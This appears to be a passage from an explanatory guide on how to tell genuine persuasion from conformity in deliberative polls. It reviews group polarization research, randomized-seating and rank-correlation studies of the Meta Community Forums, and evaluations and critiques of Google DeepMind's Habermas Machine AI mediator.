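Sunstein gives two explanations for such results. One is social comparison, in which people learn where others stand and adjust their own position to be seen favourably. The other is a limited pool of arguments. If four of the five residents favour heat pumps and each resident knows two arguments for their own side, the group may hear eight arguments in favour and two against. Even a resident who doesn't care about the others' approval and weighs all ten arguments fairly will probably come to favour heat pumps more. Polarization can therefore result from one-sided information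 even when nobody is conforming.

Deliberative polls differ from these experiments in three ways. They assign a random sample to groups at random, whereas the Colorado groups were like-minded by design. Stoner's students and the mock jurors had to settle on a joint answer, which gives people a reason to support whatever view is gaining ground. Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach a joint decision, and the organisers firmly discourage shows of hands. They also receive a balanced briefing and hear from experts who disagree, whereas all the arguments in the experiments that Sunstein reviews came from the participants.

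Sunstein thinks the briefing is probably why deliberative polls do not consistently polarize, though some of their results fit the law. In one American poll, average support for more spending on education, already high, rose from 2.71 to 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 3. But the share who wanted to make divorce harder rose from 36 to 57 percent, turning a minority view into a majority one. Results for a whole sample are a poor test of the law, because polarization happens within groups.

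Westwood looked at individuals instead, in an online deliberative poll on American politics in 2004, and found that they moved toward the middle almost as often as toward an extreme. Of nine questions, the average participant moved toward an extreme on 2.40, toward the middle on 2.17 and not at all on 4.43.

Luskin and colleagues credit all these features of the design, but their evidence cannot separate the features' effects because the 21 polls shared nearly all of them. They suggest experiments that vary one feature at a time. An organiser who has to leave one out, perhaps because a council insists on a joint recommendation, cannot assume that the reassuring results will still apply.

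### What random seating reveals

Random assignment allows a more precise test. When people choose their own companions, friends may have similar opinions because they were alike to begin with or had read the same news. If people are assigned to groups at random, any link between a person's final opinion and their companions' initial opinions must come from sitting together or from chance.

The Tanzanian researchers used this logic and found no clear peer effect, but noisy answers made their test weak. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, developed a method that deals with noise directly. They applied it to a meeting about the American budget deficit that AmericaSpeaks held in 19 cities on one day in June 2010. Organisers shuffled cards with table numbers and handed them out at the door. The study covers 2,793 people at 339 tables,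 typically of about ten, each with a moderator. Participants rated six ways of cutting the deficit on a five-point scale when they arrived and again at the end of the day.

The method treats each answer as a sum:

answer = constant + *θ* + *ζ* + noise

Here *θ* is the person's general position from left to right, and *ζ* is what is distinctive about their view of this proposal. A lifelong conservative might have a high *θ* but still want to cut military spending, which would show up in *ζ* for that question. Because *θ* affects all of a person's answers while noise affects each one separately, asking about several proposals lets the model estimate *θ*. Esterling and colleagues count as persuasion only the changes in *θ* and *ζ* that are linked to the person's table.

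They found a large effect on *θ*. The more conservative a person's companions were on arrival, the further that person moved to the right, and liberal companions had the opposite effect. A standard regression on the raw answers showed significant effects on only two of the six proposals, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. A null result from this simpler method is therefore weak evidence that peers had no influence.

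The effects on *ζ* were also strong. When the others at a table changed their views on a specific proposal by more than their ideology would predict, a person at that table tended to change in the same direction. This was equally true of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Although seating was random, this result may not come entirely from participants influencing each other, because the people at a table also shared a moderator. AmericaSpeaks trained moderators to stay out of the argument, but if some let their opinions show, they could have shifted whole tables in the same direction.

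### Peer influence and polarization

Esterling and colleagues concluded that their tables did not polarize. They reasoned that if groups polarize, conservatives should respond more and more strongly as their table becomes more conservative, and liberals should do the same as theirs becomes more liberal. They found neither pattern, and the results held when they repeated the analysis with data from a 2007 meeting on health care in California.

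This is a stricter definition of polarization than Sunstein's. His law requires only that a right-leaning group move further right, which a steady pull from conservative companions could be enough to cause. The study shows that this pull did not grow among like-minded people, which is reassuring, but the pull may still have done harm.

Random seating also doesn't show how people at a table influence one another. At a table with seven conservatives, a participant hears more conservative arguments than at a table with three, but also has more conservatives to please or defer to. Esterling and colleagues argue that participants were not conforming, because they filled in the final survey privately at the end of the day. But people who sincerely deferred to the majority would give the same answers in private, so a private survey filters out only compliance.

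They also report that liberals who found the discussion informative tended to become more favourable to spending cuts, and conservatives who did tended to become more favourable to taxing the rich. Simple party loyalty cannot explain these shifts. But people who have just changed their minds have a motive to call the discussion informative, and the immigration experiment by Minozzi and colleagues suggested that people can feel informed without having learned more.

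An organiser could separate the effect of arguments from that of head count by randomizing the two independently. For example, some groups of tenants might have three supporters of heat pumps and seven opponents, and others the reverse, with every group given the same briefing pack of strong arguments in favour. Comparing these groups would show the effect of head count. Supporters would still add arguments of their own, so a transcript of each discussion would help.

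### Comparing public and confidential answers

If people are complying, they should say one thing to the group and another in private. Stoner checked for this in his experiment. After each group reached its unanimous decision, the students gave their own judgments again in private, and the experimenter told them they could disagree with the group. Of these private judgments, 39 percent had become riskier since the start, 16 percent had become more cautious and 45 percent had not changed. The discussion had therefore shifted some private opinions, but fewer than the group decisions suggested. The recorded discussions about the Penn State coach gave a similarly mixed result, with some students changing their position only aloud.

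Deliberative polls normally have no public answers to compare with the confidential ones, because a show of hands would create the pressure that organisers want to avoid. Asking everyone for both answers in the same order is also risky, because Deutsch and Gerard's subjects found it harder to abandon an answer once they had recorded it. Someone who has just raised a hand may stick to that position on the ballot.

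A better approach is to have a randomly chosen half of the groups vote by a show of hands and the other half vote only on paper. Suppose 78 percent of tenants in the first half raise their hands for heat pumps and 66 percent in the second half support them on paper. The 12-point gap estimates how much the public setting inflated support. But with 100 tenants in each half, the margin of error would also be about 12 points, and larger once you account for people in the same group influencing each other. The check therefore needs several hundred people, or several events that use the same procedure. Groups should not know in advance which method they will use, since people who expect a public vote may also argue differently.

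### Asking again after the group has dispersed

Once participants go home, they no longer have to get along with their group, so opinions that depended on its approval should fade. Several deliberative polls have included a later survey. Most of the shift in policy opinions at America in One Room had faded ten months later. Participants in the 2009 European poll still differed from the control group after more than two months.

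Opinion changes based on evidence can fade too, so the overall rate of fading is a poor measure of social pressure. When groups are assigned at random, an organiser can learn more by estimating the companions' influence twice, first from answers at the end of the event and then from answers two months later. Suppose that people whose companions started 0.1 more favourable to heat pumps finish the event 0.03 more favourable themselves, and that two months later this difference has vanished. If the average shift across all the groups is still there, then whatever the groups had in common, such as the briefing and the experts, had a lasting effect, but the influence of particular companions did not.

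That would be good evidence that other group members had exerted temporary pressure, though people may also forget what a neighbour said sooner than what they read in a briefing. The later survey should ask for the main reason behind each answer, which would help to distinguish pressure from forgetting. Someone other than the group's moderator should send it, and organisers should follow up persistently with people who do not reply, because those who felt pushed into agreeing may be the least willing to respond.

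## Testing whether opinions were reshuffled or only compressed

When opinions in a group become less spread out, everyone may have moved towards the average together, or people may have changed their minds separately and happened to end up closer. The standard deviation falls in both cases. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing them by measuring opinion mixing, the extent to which people change rank order on an opinion scale between two surveys. They reason that conformity brings opinions closer together but leaves the same people at the top and bottom, whereas people who reconsider a question for themselves will often change places.

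### Counting the pairs that swapped places

Suppose the five residents rate the heat pump plan from 0 to 10 before and after the meeting. In one possible outcome, everyone moves halfway to the average. In another, the group ends up with the same five ratings, but the residents have traded them with one another.

| Resident | Before | Compressed | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith | 2 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
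| Dev | 4 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Carla | 5 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Ben | 7 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Ana | 9 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Average | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Goyal and colleagues measure the difference with Kendall's rank correlation:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs that swapped) / all pairs

Five people make ten pairs. In the compressed version, no pair swaps, so *τ* is 1. In the reshuffled version, Edith overtakes Dev, Ben and Ana, and Carla overtakes Ben and Ana. Five of the ten pairs swap, so *τ* is 0. A complete reversal would give −1.

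Real survey answers are whole numbers, so many people tie. To break ties, Goyal and colleagues add a small random number to each person's answers, using the same number in both surveys. Two people who tie in both surveys therefore count as keeping their order. But a pair that ties in only one survey has an even chance of counting as a swap, so compression alone can lower the correlation a little. If the compressed ratings are rounded to 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, Dev and Carla tie, and *τ* is either 1 or 0.8.

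### The Meta Community Forums

Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two online deliberative polls that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta. In the first, in December 2022, people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality. In the second, in October 2023, people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Participants talked by video in rooms of about 5 to 12 people, where software managed the speaking queue and limited each turn to 45 seconds. Both polls had no-contact control groups.

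| | 2022 deliberators | 2022 controls | 2023 deliberators | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median rank correlation | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

The rank correlation (*τ*) was lower among deliberators than among controls on 97 percent of the questions in 2022 and 93 percent in 2023. The difference was consistent but small. The share of pairs that swapped order, (1 − *τ*)/2, was about 38 percent among deliberators and 35 percent among controls in 2022, and 34 and 31 percent in 2023. Most of the reshuffling therefore happened without any deliberation. The 97 and 93 percent figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people answered every question.

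The controls' opinions converged too. Their variance fell on nearly every question, although all they had done was answer a survey twice. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to panel conditioning. In 2022 the typical fall was larger among controls than among deliberators, so an organiser with no control group could have credited the event with bringing people together when it had, if anything, kept them apart. (A fall of 6.8 percent in variance is a fall of about 3.5 percent in standard deviation. If the groups in the 21 earlier polls would have converged that much anyway, this would account for well over half of their small average homogenization.)

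Deliberation made the changes in variance differ more from question to question. The standard deviation of these changes was 10.1 percentage points among deliberators and 3.4 among controls in 2022, and 5.9 and 3.7 in 2023. Discussion seems to have moved opinions closer together on some questions and further apart on others, which an average across all questions would hide.

Goyal and colleagues also report that people with extreme first answers moved back towards the average slightly more if they had deliberated. This adds little to the finding on rank order. They measure the movement as the negative correlation between a person's first answer and their later change. If the spread of opinion stays the same, the size of that correlation is √((1 − *r*)/2), where *r* is the ordinary correlation between first and second answers. Anything that makes second answers harder to predict from first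 answers will therefore look like movement towards the average.

The comparison with controls also has a weakness, because self-selection could explain part of the difference. Goyal and colleagues describe the assignment to groups as random, but attendance was not random. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 38.9 percent of the people invited to deliberate in the 2023 forum completed the process, compared with 73.8 percent of the controls. In Germany, deliberators and controls already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, by up to 1.1 points on the 10-point scale.

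### What people said before opinions moved

To investigate why opinions change, Goyal and colleagues studied transcripts from a third event, *Shaping Our Future*, held online in 2021 with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. The 617 participants met in 116 small groups and discussed eight proposals, such as electing the president by national popular vote and giving every adult $1,000 a month. The event had no control group.

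OpenAI's GPT-4 rated each of 6,232 statements from 1 to 5 for justification and for novelty. A later model, GPT-4o, labelled each statement's stance as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). The researchers then averaged the scores for each proposal in each group.

The ratings for justification and novelty use a method from *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024). In that study, eight research assistants rated 30 of the statements. GPT-4's ratings were closer than those of individual assistants to the average of the remaining assistants' ratings, but pairs of assistants came closer than GPT-4 on justification, and groups of three came closer on both measures. The assistants agreed with each other only moderately about justification and weakly about novelty.

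Four graduate students checked the stance labels on another 40 statements, and all four agreed on only 15 of them. For each student in turn, the researchers tested whether the student or the model was closer to the average of the other three. The model was closer in 36 of the 160 comparisons, the student was closer in 10, and 114 were ties. So the model is about as good as one careful person, which is adequate for averages over many statements but not for judging a single statement.

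"Justification" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. The model rated whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A moving story about a neighbour's medical bills would score well even if it was unrepresentative, and a sound argument without an example would score badly. Goyal and colleagues interpret their results as support for well-reasoned argument, but the measure can't show whether a statement that scored well offered good evidence or just a good story.

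Their regression predicts how far a group's average opinion on a proposal moved, on a scale from 0 to 10. It adjusts for the group's starting average, the proposal and the number of statements. The relevant part is

predicted shift = 1.60 × support + 0.47 × support × justification

where support and justification are measured from their averages. Take two groups with average justification, one with a mean stance of 1.0 and the other with 1.5. The regression predicts that opinion in the second will move 0.8 points further towards the proposal. If both groups score one point above average on justification, the predicted gap grows to about 1.0.

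Novelty made no detectable difference to the link between support and opinion change. Its estimate was −0.12, compared with 0.47 for justification. Goyal and colleagues suggest that facilitators should encourage people to give reasons and worry less about introducing new information. I don't think the data support that yet. The gap between the two estimates is only about 1.7 times its standard error (ignoring any correlation between them), so it could be due to chance. Human raters also found novelty harder to agree on, and a noisy measure tends to hide real effects.

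Westwood provides some support for the advice, finding that well-justified arguments addressed to a participant predicted opinion change but gains in factual knowledge did not.

### People who stayed silent

On a typical proposal, 28 percent of a group's members said nothing, but their opinions followed the discussion too. A one-point difference in average support predicted a 1.19-point shift among silent members, and the link was again stronger in groups that gave more examples.

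This result deals with the objection that people won over by the briefing might have spoken in favour of the proposal, so that their change of mind caused the supportive discussion instead of resulting from it. Silent members can't have contributed to the discussion in this way. The organisers also assigned people to rooms at random, so it is hard to see why silent members of a supportive group would have moved further unless something in that room affected them.

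The estimate still isn't causal, because nobody randomly assigned people to silence, and those who disagreed with a supportive group may have been the most likely to keep quiet. If they started with unusually low ratings, regression to the mean would raise those ratings, and adjusting for the starting average may not fully correct for this. The analysis also treats its 460 combinations of group and proposal as independent, although one charismatic speaker could have swayed a group on several proposals. This matters most for the interaction with justification, which is only modestly significant (*p* = 0.021).

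Even a causal estimate would not separate the influence of arguments from that of head count, the same problem as at the AmericaSpeaks tables.

### Reshuffling without reasoning

The inference from mixed-up ranks to careful thought has a simpler problem, which is that random answers also change the order. Suppose a share *q* of deliberators chose their second answers at random from the same mix of answers as everyone else, while the others behaved exactly like the controls. The rank correlation would fall to roughly

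(1 − *q*) × the controls' correlation

If *q* is 0.16, the controls' 0.296 in 2022 falls to about 0.248, the deliberators' score. A share of 0.15 would explain the whole difference in 2023. One careless participant in six seems a lot for people who had stayed for a weekend of discussion. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®*, correct answers to nine factual questions about the 2022 topic rose by an average of about ten percentage points, which suggests that many people were paying attention. But a smaller amount of carelessness could explain part of the difference. A good briefing could also have had the opposite effect, by making second answers more stable and so hiding some real reshuffling.

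Conformity can also reshuffle opinions. Goyal and colleagues assume that it pulls everyone towards one average, but participants in a deliberative poll meet in separate groups, each with its own average. In this example, six tenants are split into two groups, and each tenant moves 80 percent of the way to their group's average.

| Group | Before | Group average | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 6, 10 | 7 | 6.6, 6.8, 7.6 |
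| Second | 0, 7, 8 | 5 | 4.0, 5.4, 5.6 |

Nobody has changed places within a group, so *τ* is 1 in each. But the tenants who started at 5 and 6 in the first group have both overtaken the tenants who started at 7 and 8 in the second. Across all six people, 4 of the 15 pairs have swapped, so *τ* is 0.47. An organiser who calculated only the overall figure would see a lot of opinion mixing, even though conformity produced all of it.

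The same thing can happen between countries. The formula compares every pair of deliberators, so a Brazilian can swap places with a German they never met. Brazilians began at 4.44 and Germans at 3.16 on whether people should be able to use chatbots in their relationships without telling the other person. Relative to their controls, Brazilian deliberators then moved down by 0.73 and Germans up by 0.45. Some pairs would have swapped even if everyone within each country had moved by the same amount.

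### Persuasion without reshuffling

Evidence can also persuade everyone without changing how their ratings are ranked. If the engineer's report on the unsafe flue raises each resident's rating by one point, the ratings go from 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 to 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. *τ* is 1, even though all five residents have responded to the same fact.

A similar pattern may be common. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) draws on many randomized experiments to argue that opposing groups respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same amount. For example, supporters and opponents of immigration both become a little more favourable when they read arguments for it, and the gap between them remains.

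*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compared information with social cues in ten experiments on vaccines and masks, with 85,191 respondents. In 2022, a message about an expected winter surge and the value of boosters raised people's intention to get one by more than eight percentage points. The effect was similar across the parties, so their relative positions did not change. In October 2020, telling people that Donald Trump had endorsed a vaccine made Democrats less willing to take it and strong Republicans more willing, which shifted the groups' positions relative to each other.

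These experiments compare the averages of large groups, so they don't show whether individual Republicans or Democrats changed rank relative to one another. Parallel movement also doesn't prove that evidence changed people's minds, since an endorsement by the government scientist Anthony Fauci in the same October survey raised willingness by 5.5 points without a clear difference between the parties. But the results are a good reason not to treat a high rank correlation as a sign that people ignored the evidence.

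### Measuring the order within each group

Rank correlation is more useful when an organiser calculates it separately for each small group and averages the results. In the example with two groups of three, this would give 1, showing that opinions had only been compressed. To allow for ordinary noise, the organiser should do the same for the control group after randomly sorting its members into imaginary groups of the same size within each country. If people changed groups during the event, the organiser should match each question to the group that discussed it.

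If the order of opinions changes more within real groups than within the imaginary ones, a uniform drift towards each group's average cannot be the whole explanation, but uneven conformity still could be. Suppose Edith gives in to the majority and moves from 2 to 8, while Dev holds out at 4. She now ranks above him, though she heard no good argument. Conformity is likely to be uneven, because about a quarter of the subjects in the line experiment never yielded.

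A third survey a couple of months later can help rule out carelessness. Deliberators' second answers should predict their third answers less well than the controls' do if the extra reshuffling was random, and at least as well if deliberators had settled on new opinions. Some people may return to their original views, which complicates this test.

The within-group version needs a lot of data. For eight people whose first and second answers are unrelated, the standard error of *τ* is about 0.29, so the value for a single group is almost uninformative. Detecting a difference of 0.05 on a single question would take roughly 500 groups of deliberators and as many imaginary control groups. The 2022 forum had 2,069 rooms, but a local event with a dozen groups can only average over many questions and look for large differences. Meta held another forum in November 2025, on AI glasses and other wearables.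 Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) again compared participants with controls, which gives another chance to check whether the difference recurs.

The measure is most informative alongside the tests from earlier sections. Suppose the housing association finds that tenants changed places within their groups more than the controls did, that the new order lasted two months, and that companions' starting opinions had no detectable influence, in a sample large enough to find one. Neither conformity nor carelessness would easily explain that combination. If instead tenants kept their original order and every group moved up by a similar amount, the cause is probably something the groups had in common, and an information-only arm would show whether the briefing alone could produce the shift.

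## Judging consensus statements written by an AI mediator

In the events described so far, participants talked to one another and organisers measured how their opinions changed. An AI mediator is a language model system that reads participants' opinions and drafts a statement for the group. This statement is the main product, and participants may never see each other's words. That makes agreement harder to interpret, because participants can all approve the same statement without their views on the question having moved any closer.

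The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Suppose the five residents used the system to discuss heat pumps. They would go through these steps:

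1. Each resident rates a position statement, such as "The block should replace its gas boiler with heat pumps", on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".
2. Each resident privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
3. A language model reads the five opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements, texts meant to express the group's common ground.
4. A second model, called a reward model, predicts from each resident's opinion how that resident would rank the 16 drafts.
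5. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes, and the draft that wins this simulated election goes to the residents. The system repeats the process to give them several statements to compare.
6. The residents rate and rank the statements themselves, which decides the first winner.
7. Each resident privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the critiques, and the residents rate and rank those too.
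8. The residents choose between the first winner and the revised winner, then rate the position statement again.

In the experiments, groups typically discussed three questions in about an hour, and rated the position statements before the first discussion and after the last.

The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. If one draft would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, it wins. The method also prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three residents want a hybrid system, two want gas, and the model has written three nearly identical drafts for the hybrid and one for gas. If everyone had a single vote, each hybrid draft might get one and the gas draft would win with two. Under the Schulze method, a hybrid draft wins because three of the five residents prefer every hybrid draft to the gas draft.

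The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants rated as high quality, and the reward model on how participants ranked statements. The system therefore searches for a text that people will like, but it cannot check whether the text is true.

### The 2022 forerunner

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the mediator, which picked the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can gain influence over an average by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Rankings limit how much influence people can gain this way.

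In about half of the discussions, group members started on different sides of the position statement. In 40.8 percent of those discussions, every member at least somewhat agreed with one of the system's statements. But they were rating a different statement from the one that had divided them, so their agreement does not show that anyone changed their mind.

In one published example, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. Two were broadly happy with the current limits, and the third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution, fuel use and deaths. The system's statement said the current limits were appropriate, but called for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel use and pollution. The third person could sincerely agree with most of that and still want lower limits.

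Bakker and colleagues also tested whether people agreed with the statements only because they were well written. They secretly left some members' opinions out when generating a statement, then asked everyone to rate it. The people left out agreed with it 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same, so agreement depended on content as well as style. The researchers still concede that "we do not know exactly why the statements are preferred", and suggest that better writing may explain some of the preference.

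### Preference, endorsement and quality

Tessler and colleagues evaluated the Habermas Machine on several measures, including endorsement, which is a participant's rating of how much they personally agree with a group statement.

| Yardstick | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Members of 75 groups with a human mediator | Which statement do you rank higher? | AI 56%, human 44% |
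| Endorsement | The same people | Do you personally agree with this statement? | Higher for the AI (odds ratio 1.36) |
| Quality | The same people | How good is the argument, whatever your own view? | Higher for the AI (odds ratio 1.54) |
| Outside ratings | 155 people who had not taken part | How does the statement rate on nine qualities? | AI ahead on clarity and some others |
| Revision | 1,692 people in 349 groups | Do you prefer the first winner or the revised one? | Revised, 64% to 68% of the time |
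| Group agreement | The same 1,692 people | Do you agree with the position statement? | Up by about 8 points |

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers randomly chose one member of each six-person group, trained that person to write group statements, and paid a bonus for each statement the group preferred. These mediators were amateurs, and they could not revise after hearing objections because the comparison left out the critique round. A professional would normally ask questions and test proposals before settling on a text. The result therefore shows that the system was modestly better than motivated amateurs at writing a first draft.

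The odds ratio for endorsement is modest too. If half of the human statements' ratings were above some point on the scale, about 58 percent of the AI statements' ratings would be. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human ones. Length affected people's ratings, but the AI's lead in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

The outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's perspective and less like one person's opinion. They saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Yet the paper's summary reports that outside judges gave the AI higher ratings for "perceived fairness". With a strict correction for testing nine qualities, only the difference in clarity and information would remain statistically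 significant.

People might prefer a revised statement just because it came later and they had put work into it. The researchers therefore ran an extra experiment in which 245 people all wrote critiques, then compared statements from a system that had received the critiques with statements from one that had not. Participants ranked the statements based on critiques higher. In their judgment, the critiques improved the text, whether or not they affected anyone's opinions.

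### What the group agreement index measures

High endorsement may mean only that the mediator has found words that everyone already agreed with. To find out whether groups had become less divided on the question itself, Tessler and colleagues used the position statement, which stayed the same throughout. Their group agreement index is

index = | % who agree − % who disagree |

A group split 3 to 2 scores 60 − 40 = 20, one split 4 to 1 scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. If one member is neutral and the others split 3 to 1, the score is 60 − 20 = 40.

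The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises the index by 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions.

In the first cohort, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. If all the newly unanimous groups had started at 4 against 1, the lone dissenters who switched sides would account for 6.3 of that cohort's 8.6 points. A lone dissenter who joins the other four may have heard a good argument, but Asch's subjects also yielded most often when everyone else in the group disagreed with them.

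The index measures how many people are on each side, not how strongly they feel. Suppose the residents' ratings go from 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3 to 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3. The index jumps from 20 to 60, although only one person has moved, by two points. If the ratings instead go from 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1 to 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3, the standard deviation falls from 2.9 to 1.0 but the index stays at 20. An organiser should report both the index and the standard deviation.

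The index also says nothing about which side gained. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent and the minority in 20 to 26 percent, depending on the cohort. (The next section covers how much weight the statements themselves gave to minority views.)

### Reading opinions without a mediator

To test whether participants had moved closer together just because they found out what others in their group thought, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. The agreement index in these groups did not rise (it changed by −0.5 points, with a standard error of 1), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

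This is the most informative comparison in the study. People in this arm answered the same surveys, so panel conditioning and noisy answers are unlikely to explain the rise in agreement in the mediated groups. They could also see how many others disagreed with them and why. If seeing a head count or reading other people's reasons in their original wording were enough to increase agreement, it should have risen in this arm too.

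But the two procedures differed in more than the mediator. People who only read opinions wrote no critiques and saw no revised statements, so they spent less time on each question. The researchers also recruited them separately instead of randomly assigning people to a procedure. Part of the gap could come from the extra effort or from differences between the samples.

An exploratory analysis suggests that the effect isn't specific to AI. When a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, the group converged to a similar degree. Groups may converge because they receive a text presented as speaking for them.

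### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the system on a more representative sample, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. These participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Agreement within the groups rose by a similar amount to that seen among participants from the recruitment platform.

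Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also check whether different groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
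| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the first two is strong. The other three results are marginal, and with nine questions tested, one or more of them could easily be due to chance. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

In the Manchester deliberative poll, participants also became less keen on prison after learning how many people Britain already locked up. The virtual assembly had no fact-finding stage or expert testimony, yet opinion moved in the same direction within an hour. Perhaps the case for fewer prisoners is so persuasive that a few participants' opinions were enough to spread it. The AI mediator's statements might also have leaned that way regardless of what participants wrote. The researchers tested for this, and a later section examines their test. The assembly had no control group, so its results alone aren't enough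 to choose between these explanations.

### What the results show about evidence

Participants wrote down whatever they already believed, and the mediator worked from that. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system "does not inform participants" and assumes that they are already informed. If all five residents rely on an old gas price, their consensus statement will probably repeat the mistake, even if it is better written than their own opinions. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.

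Participants could still have learned from one another. Most gave reasons for their opinions, and the statements included some of those reasons. If Ana mentions that the old flue fails a safety rule and the mediator includes this, Edith might change her mind on the merits. In surveys afterwards, participants often said they had learned about the issue, but they took no factual quiz that could confirm this.

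Pressure to please others is less of a concern than in a meeting, because participants wrote and voted in private and never met. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. However, privacy does not prevent informational conformity. A statement that begins "We believe" implies that Edith's neighbours share a position, and she may take this as a sign that the position is right, even though a model wrote the statement before any of them had approved it.

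People who endorsed the final statement more strongly ended up closer to where the rest of their group had started. Tessler and colleagues infer that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. It is equally possible that people who had already moved towards the group found its statement easier to endorse, or that agreeable people tend to do both.

After each discussion, participants answered two questions about their own view:

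- **Had it changed?** In 60.3 percent of cases they said no, and in 30.1 percent they said it had moved closer to the group's opinion.
- **What expressed it best?** In 66.6 percent of cases they chose the final group statement, and in 33.3 percent they chose their own original text.

These answers must overlap in at least 26.9 percent of cases (60.3 + 66.6 − 100), where a participant said both that their view had not changed and that the group statement expressed it better than their own words had. Persuasion can't easily explain those cases. Participants had written their own texts in five minutes, averaging 65 words, and were comparing them with a polished text about twice as long. Some may have agreed with points in it that they had not thought to mention, and others may just have liked the wording.

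Choosing the group statement is therefore poor evidence that people changed their minds. The rise in the agreement index is better evidence, because it depends on a sentence the mediator did not write. It shows that some people changed their answers, but not why.

### Criticisms and replies

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the process should not be called deliberation, because people who interact only with a machine never have to deal with one another. Sætra notes that the experiments did not measure trust, empathy or respect between participants, and that the system may produce a "linguistic compromise" without addressing the underlying tensions. People who see an AI as neutral may also examine its statements less critically.

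In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine treats people's preferences as fixed inputs to add up, whereas deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be. Palomo Hernández also thinks the design makes agreement compulsory, because it leaves no room for a group to conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe similarly questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. Habermas said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025).

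Another objection is that the simulated election gives everyone an equal vote. In a letter responding to the study, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh argue for considering how much each person has at stake. If Ben is moving out next month and Edith will live with the new heating for 20 years, it isn't obvious that their rankings should count equally.

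Tessler and colleagues anticipated some of this, saying that a group statement need not express a single view and that people may endorse one because it describes their disagreement fairly. This answers, at least in principle, the claim that the design rules out disagreement, since a statement could describe the residents as agreeing about safety but not about cost. It also makes endorsement harder to interpret, because a high rating can mean either that people share a view or that they accept a description of their dispute. Ana and Edith could both give such a statement the top rating while disagreeing as much as ever.

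The critics are right that participants did not argue with one another. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler called the system "minimally deliberative" when an audience member at a talk asked whether it works through reasoned argument. But participants changed some of their answers to the position statement, so their preferences were not entirely fixed. An organiser has to know what changed those answers, and better measures of trust and empathy would not show that.

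In their 2026 assessment, Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of information and focused on combining opinions fairly. They suggest that AI could also supply vetted facts, help people test their assumptions before they meet the group, or organise fact-checking by participants. They recognise that such an assistant might steer people towards a particular conclusion.

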